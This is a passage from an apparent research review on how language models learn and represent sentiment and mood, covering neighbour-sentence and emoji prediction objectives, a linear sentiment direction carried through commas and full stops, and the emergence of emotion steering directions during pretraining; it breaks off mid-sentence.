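Some targets should reward a model for tracking mood much more than words do. Suppose that a text ends with either a sad or a smiling emoji, and that the sad one has probability 0.80 if the text is gloomy and 0.20 if it is cheerful. Knowing the mood saves 0.28 bits, six times as much as it did for "grey". Emojis are an extreme case, but predicting a whole neighbouring sentence should also reward a model for tracking mood, provided that gloomy sentences tend to have gloomy neighbours.

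### Predicting the neighbouring sentences

Two years before the Amazon experiment, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained recurrent networks to do this. One network, the encoder, turns a sentence $s_i$ into a vector $h_i$. Two others, the decoders, use that vector to predict the sentence before and the sentence after. Training maximises

$$\sum_t \log P(w_{i+1}^t \mid w_{i+1}^{<t}, h_i) + \sum_t \log P(w_{i-1}^t \mid w_{i-1}^{<t}, h_i)$$

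where $w_{i+1}^t$ is word $t$ of the next sentence and $w_{i+1}^{<t}$ is the part of that sentence before it.

Each decoder is itself a next-word model. The objective differs because the decoders can access the middle sentence only through $h_i$. From "She set out two cups, looked at them, and put one back on the shelf", the network has to compute a single vector that helps to predict both the sentence about the stopped clock before it and the one about the boy with the ball after it. Whatever the three sentences have in common is very useful for this, unlike the exact wording of the middle sentence.

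The training text, 11,038 novels by unpublished writers, was also promising for mood. It contained 74 million sentences, and romance was the largest of the genres that Kiros and colleagues list. But their tests of affect all concerned opinions. They froze the encoder and trained a logistic-regression classifier on its vectors, which tests pretraining more cleanly than fine-tuning would. The classifier was right on 76.5% of film-review sentences and 80.1% of product-review sentences. After two weeks of training on novels, the encoder therefore gave worse results than a well-tuned classifier based on word counts, which reached 79.4% and 81.8%.

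These scores don't refute the hypothesis, because the two models differed in training text as well as objective. The Amazon network beat skip-thought by more than ten points on both sets of review sentences but by only 1.4 points on opinion phrases from news articles. If its objective were the main reason for the lead, we would expect a larger gap on the news phrases. The small gap fits Radford and colleagues' explanation that the training text made much of the difference.

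The most interesting result for mood is a story that the network wrote one sentence at a time, basing each sentence on the one before. Kiros and colleagues call the story nonsensical, and its plot is impossible to follow, but almost all of the second half is distressed, with trembling, darkness, guilt and screaming. We would expect this from a network that carries tone from sentence to sentence. However, the story is a single sample with no measurements, and a network trained on so much romance and fantasy may write about trembling whatever the previous sentence was.

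A later paper, *Rethinking Skip-thought* (2017), found that one decoder for both neighbours works as well as two across seven evaluation tasks. It also tried adding a further target, the input sentence itself. This didn't help the version with one decoder, and it made the original skip-thought model worse. The result fits the hypothesis loosely. To reproduce a sentence, a network needs its exact words, and mood is no help once the words are available. (The seven tasks weren't specifically about affect, so this is only indirect evidence.)

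Denoising objectives make reconstruction harder by deleting or reordering some of the words in a sentence before the model has to restore it. Masked-word training is one example. Deleting words seems more likely than shuffling them to produce a representation of mood, though this is inferred from what the model has to predict, not from experiments. Turning "She set two out cups" back into "She set out two cups" requires only English word order. If "grey" is missing from a description of a morning, the tone of the passage can help the model restore it.

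### Predicting an emoji

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from DeepMoji, a recurrent network trained to predict emojis instead of words. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*, Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) collected 1.2 billion English tweets containing at least one of 64 common emojis. They removed the emojis and trained the network to predict which one had been there, balancing the training data so that rare emojis counted as much as common ones. DeepMoji processes each tweet in both directions and then takes a weighted average over the words.

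Predicting the right emoji is hard. DeepMoji ranked it first 17.0% of the time and in its top five 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 7.8% for random guessing. A classifier that lacked the recurrent layers and mostly ignored word order reached 12.8% and 36.2%.

Felbo and colleagues tested whether the variety of emojis mattered by training a second copy of the network to predict only whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, from a set of eight. They froze both networks and trained a new output layer on each benchmark. The table reports F1 averaged over the classes for emotion and accuracy for sentiment.

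| Benchmark | No pretraining | Positive or negative emoji | 64 emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 3 emotions | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Olympic tweets, 4 classes of valence and arousal | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Personal experiences, 7 emotions | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Tweets, 2 classes of sentiment | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| YouTube comments, 2 classes of sentiment | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Tweets, 3 classes of sentiment | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

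Predicting 64 individual emojis, instead of only whether an emoji was positive or negative, raised scores by at most 0.02 on sentiment but by 0.16 on the seven emotions. The hypothesis predicts this, since a network can separate positive from negative emojis without distinguishing anger from sadness, but it can't predict all 64 well without doing so. DeepMoji's predictions also put the negative emojis in one large group, with separate clusters for sad, annoyed and angry ones.

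Two of the sentiment scores were already near 0.9 and had little room to rise, but the third was 0.56 and rose by only 0.02. A more serious concern is that the copy with two targets had fewer tweets to learn from, although Felbo and colleagues consider its 433 million enough to make the number unimportant. The design of the network mattered less than the targets. A plain recurrent network that predicted all 64 emojis scored 0.49 on the seven emotions, 0.07 below DeepMoji but well above the 0.40 scored by the copy with two targets.

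Because the networks were frozen, these scores reflect what they had learned from predicting emojis. Fine-tuning one layer at a time improved the scores by no more than 0.01. Fine-tuning all the layers at once lowered the score on the seven emotions from 0.56 to 0.42, presumably because the network overfitted that benchmark's only 1,000 labelled examples. A fine-tuned score can therefore underestimate what a model learned in pretraining as well as overestimate it.

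The DeepMoji study included no next-token model trained on the same tweets, so it doesn't show that emoji prediction is better than next-token prediction. Such a model would also have to predict the emojis, but in a tweet of average length an emoji would be about one target in twelve. Tweets with emojis are also unusually emotional, so DeepMoji's advantage over a model trained on encyclopedia articles could come from the tweets, the emoji targets or both. Only the comparison between training with two emojis and with 64 separates these effects.

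Emojis are also a better guide to emotion than to mood. They record what someone wanted to express at one moment, and the tweets averaged 11 tokens, which is too few to build a mood through details such as a third Sunday of rain.

### Masking emotion words and training on valence

Researchers can make masked-word training focus more on emotion by hiding more of the emotionally charged words. In an invented example, 5 words in every 100 are charged. If a model has to fill in a random 15% of all the words, about 5% of the words it predicts are charged. If the researchers also hide half of the charged words that remain visible, the share rises to about 17%. The drawback is that charged words are also the best clues to the tone, so the model may have to infer "gloomy" when "tearful" is hidden too.

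Wang and colleagues combined this kind of masking with contrastive training, in which a model learns to give similar items similar vectors. In their method, SoftMCL, two words or sentences count as similar if people give them similar ratings for valence on a scale from 1 to 9:

$$\Delta_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|y_i - y_j|}{8}$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the two ratings. "Bad" has a rating of 3.24, "clumsy" 4.14, "early" 5.26 and "good" 7.89. The similarity of "bad" to the other three is 0.89, 0.75 and 0.42. Dividing each by their total gives target shares of 43%, 36% and 20%. The model computes its own shares by applying softmax to the inner products between the vector for "bad" and the vectors for the other words, and training reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares. As a result, "bad" moves closer to "clumsy" than to "good", even though "good" and "bad" appear in much the same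 sentences.

They started from DeBERTa, an existing model that they compare with BERT and RoBERTa, and gave it this additional training. After fine-tuning, SoftMCL did better than plain DeBERTa on every benchmark they tried:

| Benchmark | DeBERTa | SoftMCL |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford sentences, positive or negative | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Stanford sentences, five grades | 56.9% | 59.8% |
| Film-review sentences | 89.5% | 92.6% |
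| Product-review sentences | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| IMDb reviews | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| Valence of Facebook posts (correlation) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Valence of EmoBank sentences (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.64 |

These gains don't show how well a model can learn affect from text alone, because SoftMCL also learned from human ratings of valence and DeBERTa didn't. The ratings came from a large word list and from EmoBank, a collection of rated sentences, so the last row is hardly an independent test.

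A comparison with contrastive training that uses no affective labels helps to separate the effect of the method from that of the ratings. In the unsupervised version of one such method, SimCSE, the model processes each sentence twice, with different units switched off at random, and learns to match the two resulting vectors while keeping other sentences apart. In *Emotions are Subtle*, Mohanty, Goyal and Dotterweich (2021) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model trained this way and compared it with ordinary RoBERTa on DynaSent, a set of sentences chosen or written to fool sentiment classifiers.

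They conclude that contrastive training is significantly better, but most of the gain they report comes from including the older BERT in the comparison. The contrastive model's best F1 score was close to RoBERTa's, at 81.43% against 81.36% on the first round of DynaSent and 70.5% against 70.3% on the second. Averaged over six classifier set-ups, unsupervised SimCSE was level with RoBERTa on the first round and about half a point ahead on the second, which has only 720 test sentences. Recognising the same sentence twice requires little knowledge of sentiment, and training a model to do it hardly changed its sentiment scores. The contrast with SoftMCL supports the hypothesis, although the two studies used different starting models and mostly different benchmarks.

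SoftMCL's results are also less stable than its gains over DeBERTa suggest. When Wang and colleagues removed the contrastive training on words, the score on the Stanford sentences fell from 96.5% to 94.0%. It fell to 93.7% without the contrastive training on sentences, and to 91.3% without a queue of stored examples that gives the model more sentences to compare at each step. All three scores are below the 94.8% that DeBERTa reached with no additional training. The researchers never removed the extra masking of emotion words on its own, so its contribution to the gains is unknown.

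## How transformers carry sentiment through a text

A transformer can look back at earlier words, so it needs a running estimate of sentiment less than a recurrent network does. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found that some transformers still gather sentiment at commas, full stops and names, and use the information stored there to predict later words. They also found that one direction in the activations accounts for much of how these models process sentiment. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, which are base models, so post-training can't explain the results.

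### One direction for sentiment

To find the direction, the researchers wrote artificial film reviews from a fixed template. One review began "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and ended "Conclusion: This movie is", after which the model should predict a word like "great". It should predict a word like "terrible" when "horrible" and "hated" replace "incredible" and "enjoyed".

The researchers used five methods to find a sentiment direction in the activations at the adjectives. Three were logistic regression, the difference of means and the first principal component. The fourth, K-means, sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. The fifth, distributed alignment search, uses the model's predictions. It takes a positive and a negative review, swaps the parts of their activations that lie along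 a trial direction, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the swap reverses the prediction as fully as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and at most about 0.02 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues regard them as noisy versions of the same direction. The next table gives four tests of that claim. For the first, GPT-4 labelled words from web text at the extreme ends of each direction in GPT-2, and the column gives the share of labels that matched. The second test concerns negated words in GPT-2. The last two columns show how often a swap along the direction reversed the prediction of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights.

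| Method | Extreme words | Negated words | Template reviews | Stanford phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 78% | 96% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 81% | 78% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 89% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 100% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 86% | 96% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | – | – | 0% | 0.6% |

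The methods perform similarly except in the last column, which covers phrases from real reviews. There, distributed alignment search reversed over half the predictions, while the other methods reversed no more than about a sixth. A direction that separates good adjectives from bad ones evidently overlaps with the one Pythia relies on but isn't identical to it. The researchers warn that distributed alignment search can overfit, but here it had learned from template reviews and still worked best on real ones. Its score on the Stanford phrases fell to 49.0% with two dimensions instead of one, and to 39.4% with three, which is some support for a single direction.

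The negation test used 27 examples like "You never fail." In GPT-2's first layer, the activation at "fail" lies on the negative side. By the tenth layer it has usually moved to the positive side, and it did so in all 27 cases when measured with the logistic-regression direction. The direction therefore reflects more than a list of good and bad words. Some single units seem to contribute to the change, including one that responds to "hesitate" when it follows a negation.

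Tigges and colleagues also steered GPT-2 as it continued an enthusiastic film review. The more they pushed the activations in the negative direction, the more negative the continuations became, and the text stayed fairly coherent. But they tried this on only one prompt, so the swaps are much better evidence that the direction affects predictions.

They weren't sure they had found one universal direction, and suspected it might split into more specific ones. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. It wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences. For each pair, they subtracted the activations of the negative text from those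 of the matching positive text to get a difference vector.

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average differences for new events aligned closely with a shared direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, so removing it leaves 83% to 91% of the vector's length. The averages align more closely than individual differences because averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each pair.

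Much of that remainder must come from the particular words in each pair, but some of it depends on tone. A simple classifier could identify the tone from the remainder, beating a strict baseline with shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points. Du and colleagues also removed any overlap with sentiment from the tone directions and used them to steer Llama. GPT-4o judged the steered text the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the outcome stayed positive or negative as requested in 98.7% of the texts.

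"Formal" and "casual" are styles of writing, not moods, and all three models had gone through post-training. Still, the result matters for mood because the activations may contain enough information to distinguish a gloomy paragraph from an outraged one, even when a single sentiment score would rate them as equally negative.

### Commas, full stops and names

In a next-token model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "fail" in "never fail" can therefore reflect the negation, but those at "wonderful" in "a wonderful film, said nobody who saw it" cannot reflect the reversal that follows. Only a later position, such as the full stop, can represent the sentiment of the whole sentence.

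Attention is made up of many heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Tigges and colleagues identified the important heads by swapping their outputs between positive and negative prompts. In GPT-2 small, nine heads do most of the work on the template reviews:

1. The activations at "incredible" and "enjoyed" contain sentiment.
2. Some heads copy it from there to the word "movie" in "This movie is", although "movie" is neutral.
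3. At the final "is", other heads collect sentiment from "incredible", "enjoyed" and "movie", and raise the score of words like "great".

Passing sentiment through the token "movie" makes only a small difference here. Swapping the outputs of the two main attention heads that write to that token changed the log-odds of the right answer by 7% and 4%.

Commas matter more in a harder task, which the researchers tested on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. In a short story, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves them and joins in, and both have been invited to a gala. The story ends "Jack feels very", and the model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous". Attention heads at the second "Jack" and at "feels" take most of their information from the comma after "Jack loves parties". Heads at "very" then take it from "Jack" and "feels". This path carries Jack's attitude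 to the end of the story and keeps it separate from Carl's.

To compare the commas with the words before them, the researchers swapped activations between this story and one with the preferences reversed. They froze the attention patterns so that the model couldn't stop using the altered positions. Swapping the words and commas together reduced the log-odds of the right answer by 75%, compared with 38% for the words alone and 37% for the commas alone.

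Punctuation matters more, relative to words, as distance increases. When the sentence about each character's preference ended right after the phrase, changing its full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing its words. When the researchers inserted irrelevant remarks about hats and bicycle rides, the ratio rose to 0.63 after 10 extra tokens, 0.92 after 18 and 1.15 after 22. This is what we would expect if a model benefits from summarising a sentence once and letting later positions reuse the summary. Punctuation would be a good place to look for mood if the trend continued for pages, but these insertions were only a sentence or two long.

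The same thing happens with real reviews. Tigges and colleagues took sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, added "Review Sentiment:" and kept those that contained a comma and that Pythia classified correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, while guessing would give 50%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, a loss of 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 18 of those points, or 36%. Removing random directions at every token changed the results by less than 1%.

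So nearly half the drop in accuracy came from the commas, even though the researchers hadn't chosen sentences for where their commas fell. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, hardly more than the 18 from removing only the sentiment direction. Most of what the commas contribute to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction. However, the task is explicit classification, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the commas help Pythia predict the next sentence of a review.

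Later work suggests that punctuation matters more in some models than in others. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on small logic problems ("Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"). They then set activations to zero in one layer at a time, either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy fell sharply when the punctuation activations were zeroed and stayed high when only those were kept. The same was true of 1 of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's.

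Even in GPT-2, much of the result comes from the question mark at the end of the problem, where the model has to assemble its answer anyway. Full stops give a better comparison with sentiment. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from another problem, then asked the model about the other problem's facts. When they made the swap in DeepSeek's fourth layer, the model gave the answer that fitted those facts about 60% of the time, up from about 20% in the layers before. The effect also peaked in layer 4 of GPT-2, but it was almost absent in Gemma. The researchers suggest that Gemma's longer context window, or its training by distillation from another model, may explain the difference.

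*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that articles, commas and other minor tokens carry a surprising amount of context, and that deleting them lowers scores on tests of general knowledge and of finding facts in long texts. The deletions also make the text ungrammatical, which could lower the scores by itself. Neither test measured sentiment, so the evidence that sentiment gathers at punctuation still comes mostly from GPT-2 and Pythia.

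### Forecasting the end of a sentence

The sentiment direction describes the text so far, whereas the predictors that Gagne and Dayan trained on GPT-2's activations forecast the sentiment of the finished sentence. A sentence that begins "I think this is" could easily turn out enthusiastic or scathing, and a single forecast near the middle would hide that. Their predictors therefore output ten quantiles of the final sentiment score, from 5% to 95%. One ending in twenty, for example, should score below the 5% quantile.

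Most unfinished sentences occur only once in the training data, so a predictor can't learn these figures by collecting every ending of the same beginning. It learns them from a lopsided penalty. If $y$ is the final score and $q_\alpha$ is the forecast for quantile $\alpha$, the penalty is, apart from its scale and some smoothing near zero,

$$\rho_\alpha = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q_\alpha) & \text{if } y \ge q_\alpha\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q_\alpha-y) & \text{if } y < q_\alpha\end{cases}$$

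For the 5% quantile, the loss penalizes an ending below the forecast 19 times as heavily as one the same distance above it. The total penalty is lowest when endings above the forecast are 19 times as common as endings below it, which is the definition of the 5% quantile.

The quantiles are furthest apart after words such as "so", "really" and "extremely", when a judgement is clearly coming but could be positive or negative. They usually move closer together once the judgement appears.

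The word "but" can reverse the forecast. In "I'd love to chat, but", the median forecast is high before "but" and drops sharply at it. In some cases the most extreme quantile moves towards the opposite sentiment before "but" appears, possibly because a "but" could follow. The forecasts at "but" were accurate to within 1.8 percentage points. The effect depends on what came before. "Some days are really hard, but" raises the forecast for determination, and "Sometimes he isn't very good, but" raises it for admiration. Neither phrase raises the forecast for the other sentiment, so the activations contain more than a prediction that bad will turn to good.

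To generate a sentence from the most negative 5% of those that could follow a prompt, Gagne and Dayan multiplied GPT-2's probability for each next word by the forecast chance that a sentence continuing with that word would end up in that 5%. Suppose, with invented figures, that only three words can follow "I think this is":

| Next word | GPT-2's probability | Chance of ending in the lowest 5% | Product | New probability |
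|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| great | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| wrong | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.30 |

By Bayes' rule, if the forecasts were perfect, the new probabilities would equal each word's probability given that the sentence ends in the lowest 5%. "Wrong" becomes six times as likely, but "the" remains the most likely word because many very negative sentences start with a neutral word.

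When the target was valence, most of the generated sentences scored below the chosen level. The method was less precise for the four emotions, although their scores rose strongly. It also favoured words that aren't emotional in themselves, such as "test results" for anxiety and "gym" for determination. The predictors had evidently picked up on situations as well as emotional vocabulary, as a measure of mood would need to.

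A forecast combines the tone so far with the grammar of an unfinished sentence. If "but" can overturn it, it isn't itself a mood. The grammar stops mattering at the full stop, so a researcher could see what remains by comparing forecasts at the start of the next sentence. Gagne and Dayan couldn't do this because they ran GPT-2 on each sentence separately, cutting off anything beyond 32 tokens.

### From sentences to pages

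Gagne and Dayan call for forecasts over paragraphs and chapters, and expect them to be difficult. They came closest to measuring a lasting mood when they compared Reddit users' posts on subjects like sport and politics. They ran their method in reverse to estimate how pessimistically each sentence was written, on a scale where 1 means no bias and lower values mean more pessimism. Across fifty sentences per person, 192 users who reported a diagnosis of depression averaged 0.92 and 192 controls averaged 0.97, a small but statistically significant difference.

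We learn about the writers this way, but only after someone outside the model averages fifty separate results. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) is limited as a guide to mood for the same reason. It uses depression labels as a proxy for long-term affect and trains probes on activations pooled from many posts by one user. A probe could do well on these even if the model kept no lasting representation of mood within any one post.

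Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tracked emotion through longer continuous text. They gave Reddit-style messages to two assistant models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and had each model write a reply of up to 512 tokens. They then tested whether a probe could identify the emotion of the user's message from the activations at a single position in the reply, up to 400 tokens in. The probe could still detect the emotion after hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

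In another of Zhang and Zhong's experiments, a judge model classified only 18% of Qwen's replies to angry messages as angry, so the probe wasn't simply detecting angry replies. But the reply's wording could still reveal the original emotion, because a reply to an angry message may be apologetic and one to a frightened message may be reassuring. A classifier given only the reply's text would show how much of the result this explains. The original message also stays in the context, so a model could retrieve the emotion from it at token 400 without having carried it through the previous 399 tokens.

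Both problems come from letting the surrounding words vary with the emotion. One remedy is to compare the same sentence with and without its context. *From Tone to Trajectory* (2026), a study of statements about monetary policy, includes the measurements needed for this comparison. It plots sentiment through each document by measuring how far the activations lie along a sentiment direction, once with the whole document as input and once with each sentence alone. Any gap between the two curves comes from context. However, in the whole-document version every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the curves provide little evidence about next-token models.

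To test a next-token model, a researcher could write two versions of a page. In one, a woman clears out her brother's flat after his death, and in the other she gets it ready for his return from hospital. Both versions then continue with the same paragraph about washing the windows, which ends "By then the light was". Because that paragraph is identical in both, a probe of the model's activations that can tell the versions apart at the last word must be using information from earlier in the text.

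The probe might be using the brother's death and not the gloom. The researcher would therefore train it on other gloomy and cheerful pages, such as ones about failed harvests and won matches, and test it on the pages about the flat. The passages should also avoid naming the feelings. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) has good examples of such writing. One passage conveys dread through a lift climbing towards the floor where the narrator's boss is waiting, and another conveys contentment through simmering soup and having nowhere to be before dark.

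Next, the researcher could make tone and local wording disagree by adding "It was the best soup she had ever made" to the page about the dead brother. A measure of local sentiment should rise sharply at "best", while a measure of mood should hardly change. To find out whether the model carries the mood forward, the researcher could also stop the last few positions from attending to the first page. If "failing" is still more likely after the sad version, the model must have passed something along through the paragraph about the windows, perhaps at its full stops. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) gives some reason to expect that a model passes along more than individual words. It finds that activations reflect the direction in which a text has been moving, although only over the last few words and not specifically for affect.

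The final step would be to remove the mood direction and measure how much worse the model predicts real chapters. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test for narrativity, the degree to which a text reads as a story. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found units and sparse-autoencoder features whose activity rises with narrativity. Disabling selected sets of them raised the next-token loss more on highly narrative texts than on others. If removing the mood direction raised the loss more on gloomy chapters than on neutral ones, at places like "the light was", that would be direct evidence that a model uses mood to predict text.

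## When emotion features appear during pretraining, and how much text they need

To learn when a feature appeared and how much text it took to produce, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Some developers publish theirs. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints of Crystal, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to follow anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. They report that the direction for anger resembled noise until about 48% of the way through training, and that adding it to the activations began to make the model's replies angry only at about 68%.

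Those dates are late for a model trained on over a trillion tokens. Readers could also easily mistake them for the dates when Crystal learned about anger.

### Six emotions in one training run

She and colleagues began with 1,500 short scenarios written by ChatGPT. They put these into a template that names the emotion, and paired scenarios for different emotions. In a pair for happiness, one prompt describes an unexpected compliment from a friend and ends "The intensity of happiness is:". The other might describe someone cutting into a queue and end with the same words about anger. At each checkpoint, the procedure was as follows:

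1. Run up to 256 pairs through the model and record the activations at the last token of each prompt.
2. Subtract one half of each pair from the other, rescale the differences, and take their first principal component in each layer as the emotion's direction, $v_l$.
3. Measure how far the activations $h_i^l$ of new prompts lie along that direction, using the alignment score $I_i^l = h_i^l \cdot v_l$.
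4. Steer the model by adding $40\,v_l$ in its top ten layers, and ask ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the reply.

For the ratings, a steered reply from CrystalChat counted as 10. CrystalChat is the assistant that Crystal's developers made from the final checkpoint.

After the 68% point, alignment scores for anger rose above 0.8 in the higher layers. The anger direction also changed abruptly from one checkpoint to the next around the time steering began to work. Fear developed similarly. Steering towards surprise, disgust and sadness began to work later but remained weak, and its results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The study doesn't report where happiness falls in this order.

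Crystal could write angrily when prompted to before it could be steered towards anger. She et al. conclude that expressing an emotion and being steerable towards it are separate abilities. This early angry writing is also the best evidence that Crystal represented anger before the 68% checkpoint, because a model's activations must differ between angry and calm replies. If steering fails at a checkpoint where the model can already write angrily, the steering direction or strength is probably wrong.

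### Why the dates may be misleading

She and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and list results at 7.00%, 13.99%, 20.99% and so on. These percentages almost certainly refer to the second of the model's two training phases. Tao, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Crystal* that the first phase ran for 79,721 steps on 345 billion tokens and the second for 214,387 steps on another 927 billion. Fifteen thousand steps is 7.00% of the second phase but only 5.1% of the whole. If the percentages do refer to the second phase, the model had trained on about 410 billion tokens by the 7% checkpoint, about 790 billion by 48% and about 975 billion by 68%.

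The second phase also differed from the first in ways unrelated to the amount of text. Computer code rose from about 5% of the training text to 63%. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, fell to about a sixty-fourth of its peak for that phase. Tao and colleagues also rearranged some of the text to teach the model to fill in text missing from the middle of a passage. Between the 48% and 68% points, Crystal was trained on about 185 billion tokens, of which only about 69 billion were natural language. The anger direction may have become clearer because of that text, or because smaller updates let the weights settle.

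She and her colleagues varied the learning rate only for later fine-tuning, and they tested its effect on reasoning tasks. They also computed alignment scores for Amber, a related model whose training text was about 23% code, and saw a similar pattern. That makes Crystal's unusual mix of training text a less likely explanation for the rise in scores, although it doesn't show when steering starts to work in Amber.

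*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learning rate can shift such dates by itself. The researchers trained three small models on the same text, changing only the learning rate of the readout, the vectors that turn the final activations into scores for each token. Early on, a probe could decode information about the next token that the models' own predictions didn't yet reflect. This gap closed by step 1,024 in two models, but only by step 2,048 in the one with the lowest readout learning rate. The three models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The gap occurs only early in training, so it can't explain a delay until 68%, but it is a reason not to attribute such timing to the amount of text alone.

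A more direct problem is that she and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on conversations before testing it, because the base models' replies were useless for the test. Given the message "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore!!!!", a base model wrote about a band's new album. After fine-tuning, it replied with thanks for the compliment. The paper describes this training as one pass through a tenth of a 458-million-token collection, but the settings it lists add up to only about half a million tokens.

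The fine-tuning raised scores on a science test by at most 2.7 percentage points, so it didn't transform the model's general abilities. But conversations contain a lot of emotion, and even brief training on them might sharpen an emotion direction. Later checkpoints might also learn more from the same conversations, in which case the 68% point would partly reflect how quickly Crystal can learn to hold a conversation. Computing the alignment scores on the base checkpoints, which doesn't require the model to give sensible replies, would help show how much the fine-tuning affected the result.

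Using the first principal component could also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that every difference vector consists of the same anger signal, with squared length $s$, plus random variation with a variance of 1 in each of its 4,096 numbers. For 256 such vectors, a standard result in random-matrix theory gives the first principal component (computed without subtracting the average) almost no overlap with the signal until $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{4096/256}$, or 4. The plain average of the vectors has no such threshold. These are the approximate cosine similarities with the true signal:

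| Signal strength $s$ | First principal component | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

At $s = 2$, where the principal component looks like noise, the average difference could still pick out the angrier half of a new pair 68% of the time. A signal that grew steadily through training would therefore seem to appear all at once in the principal component. The threshold for Crystal needn't be 4, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. She and colleagues also mention that differences of means can give similar alignment scores, which counts against the explanation that the principal component makes steady growth look sudden.

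The steering test may have a threshold too. In examples from CrystalChat, adding the happiness direction at strength 40 in the top seven layers changed the wording of the reply to the insult but didn't make it happy. Adding it in the top eleven produced a delighted reply. With an effect this steep, a small difference between two checkpoints can look like a new ability. The strength was also fixed, although the activations may have grown or shrunk during training. Khan and colleagues avoided that problem by scaling the strength to the length of each activation.

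Steering towards things other than emotions also worked only late in training. When She and colleagues steered the checkpoints towards correct answers on four tests of reading and science, accuracy fell at early checkpoints and rose only at later ones. On two of the tests, it rose only at the last checkpoint. This suggests that much of the delay comes from steering or from Crystal in general, and that emotions may not be especially hard to learn.

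### Did anger really come before sadness?

In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simplified model of training, stronger patterns in the text are learned sooner. This gives some theoretical reason to expect an emotion with distinctive vocabulary to emerge before a subtler one. But the order in which emotions emerged in Crystal could also be a side effect of how strong the response to each emotion was by the end of training.

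An emotion that never responds strongly to steering will seem to emerge late if emergence is defined as reaching a fixed rating. For example, if ratings for anger and sadness both started to rise at 60% of training and went up in straight lines, anger to 8 and sadness to 4, anger would reach a rating of 4 at 80% of training and sadness only at the end, even though both would reach half their final rating at 80%.

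The same choice matters for other skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks in models that included Crystal and Amber. When they dated each skill by the first checkpoint with 80% accuracy, the skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs. When they instead used a share of each model's own best score, the average correlation was only about 0.5. The tasks range from copying and translation to arithmetic and logic, but none involves sentiment or emotion, so the study can't confirm that anger comes first. Its results are still a strong reason to report both kinds of date.

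CrystalChat's replies give another reason to doubt the order. At strength 40, steering towards anger in the top seven layers was enough to make a reply to the insult abusive, but it took eleven layers to make the reply sad. The main experiments used ten, so anger was comfortably above whatever threshold applied, while sadness may have been close to it. An insult also makes an angry reply more natural than a surprised or disgusted one. Repeating the test with a bereavement, a burglary and a birthday, and adjusting the steering for each emotion, would show whether the order stays the same.

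She and her colleagues repeated the alignment measurements with five random seeds, but all five used the same training run of Crystal. A second training run could produce a different order.

### Signs of affect much earlier

Probes on base models find sentiment far sooner. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tested 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of training of OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion weights. No dialogue training came in between. Each probe had to separate two versions of a sentence:

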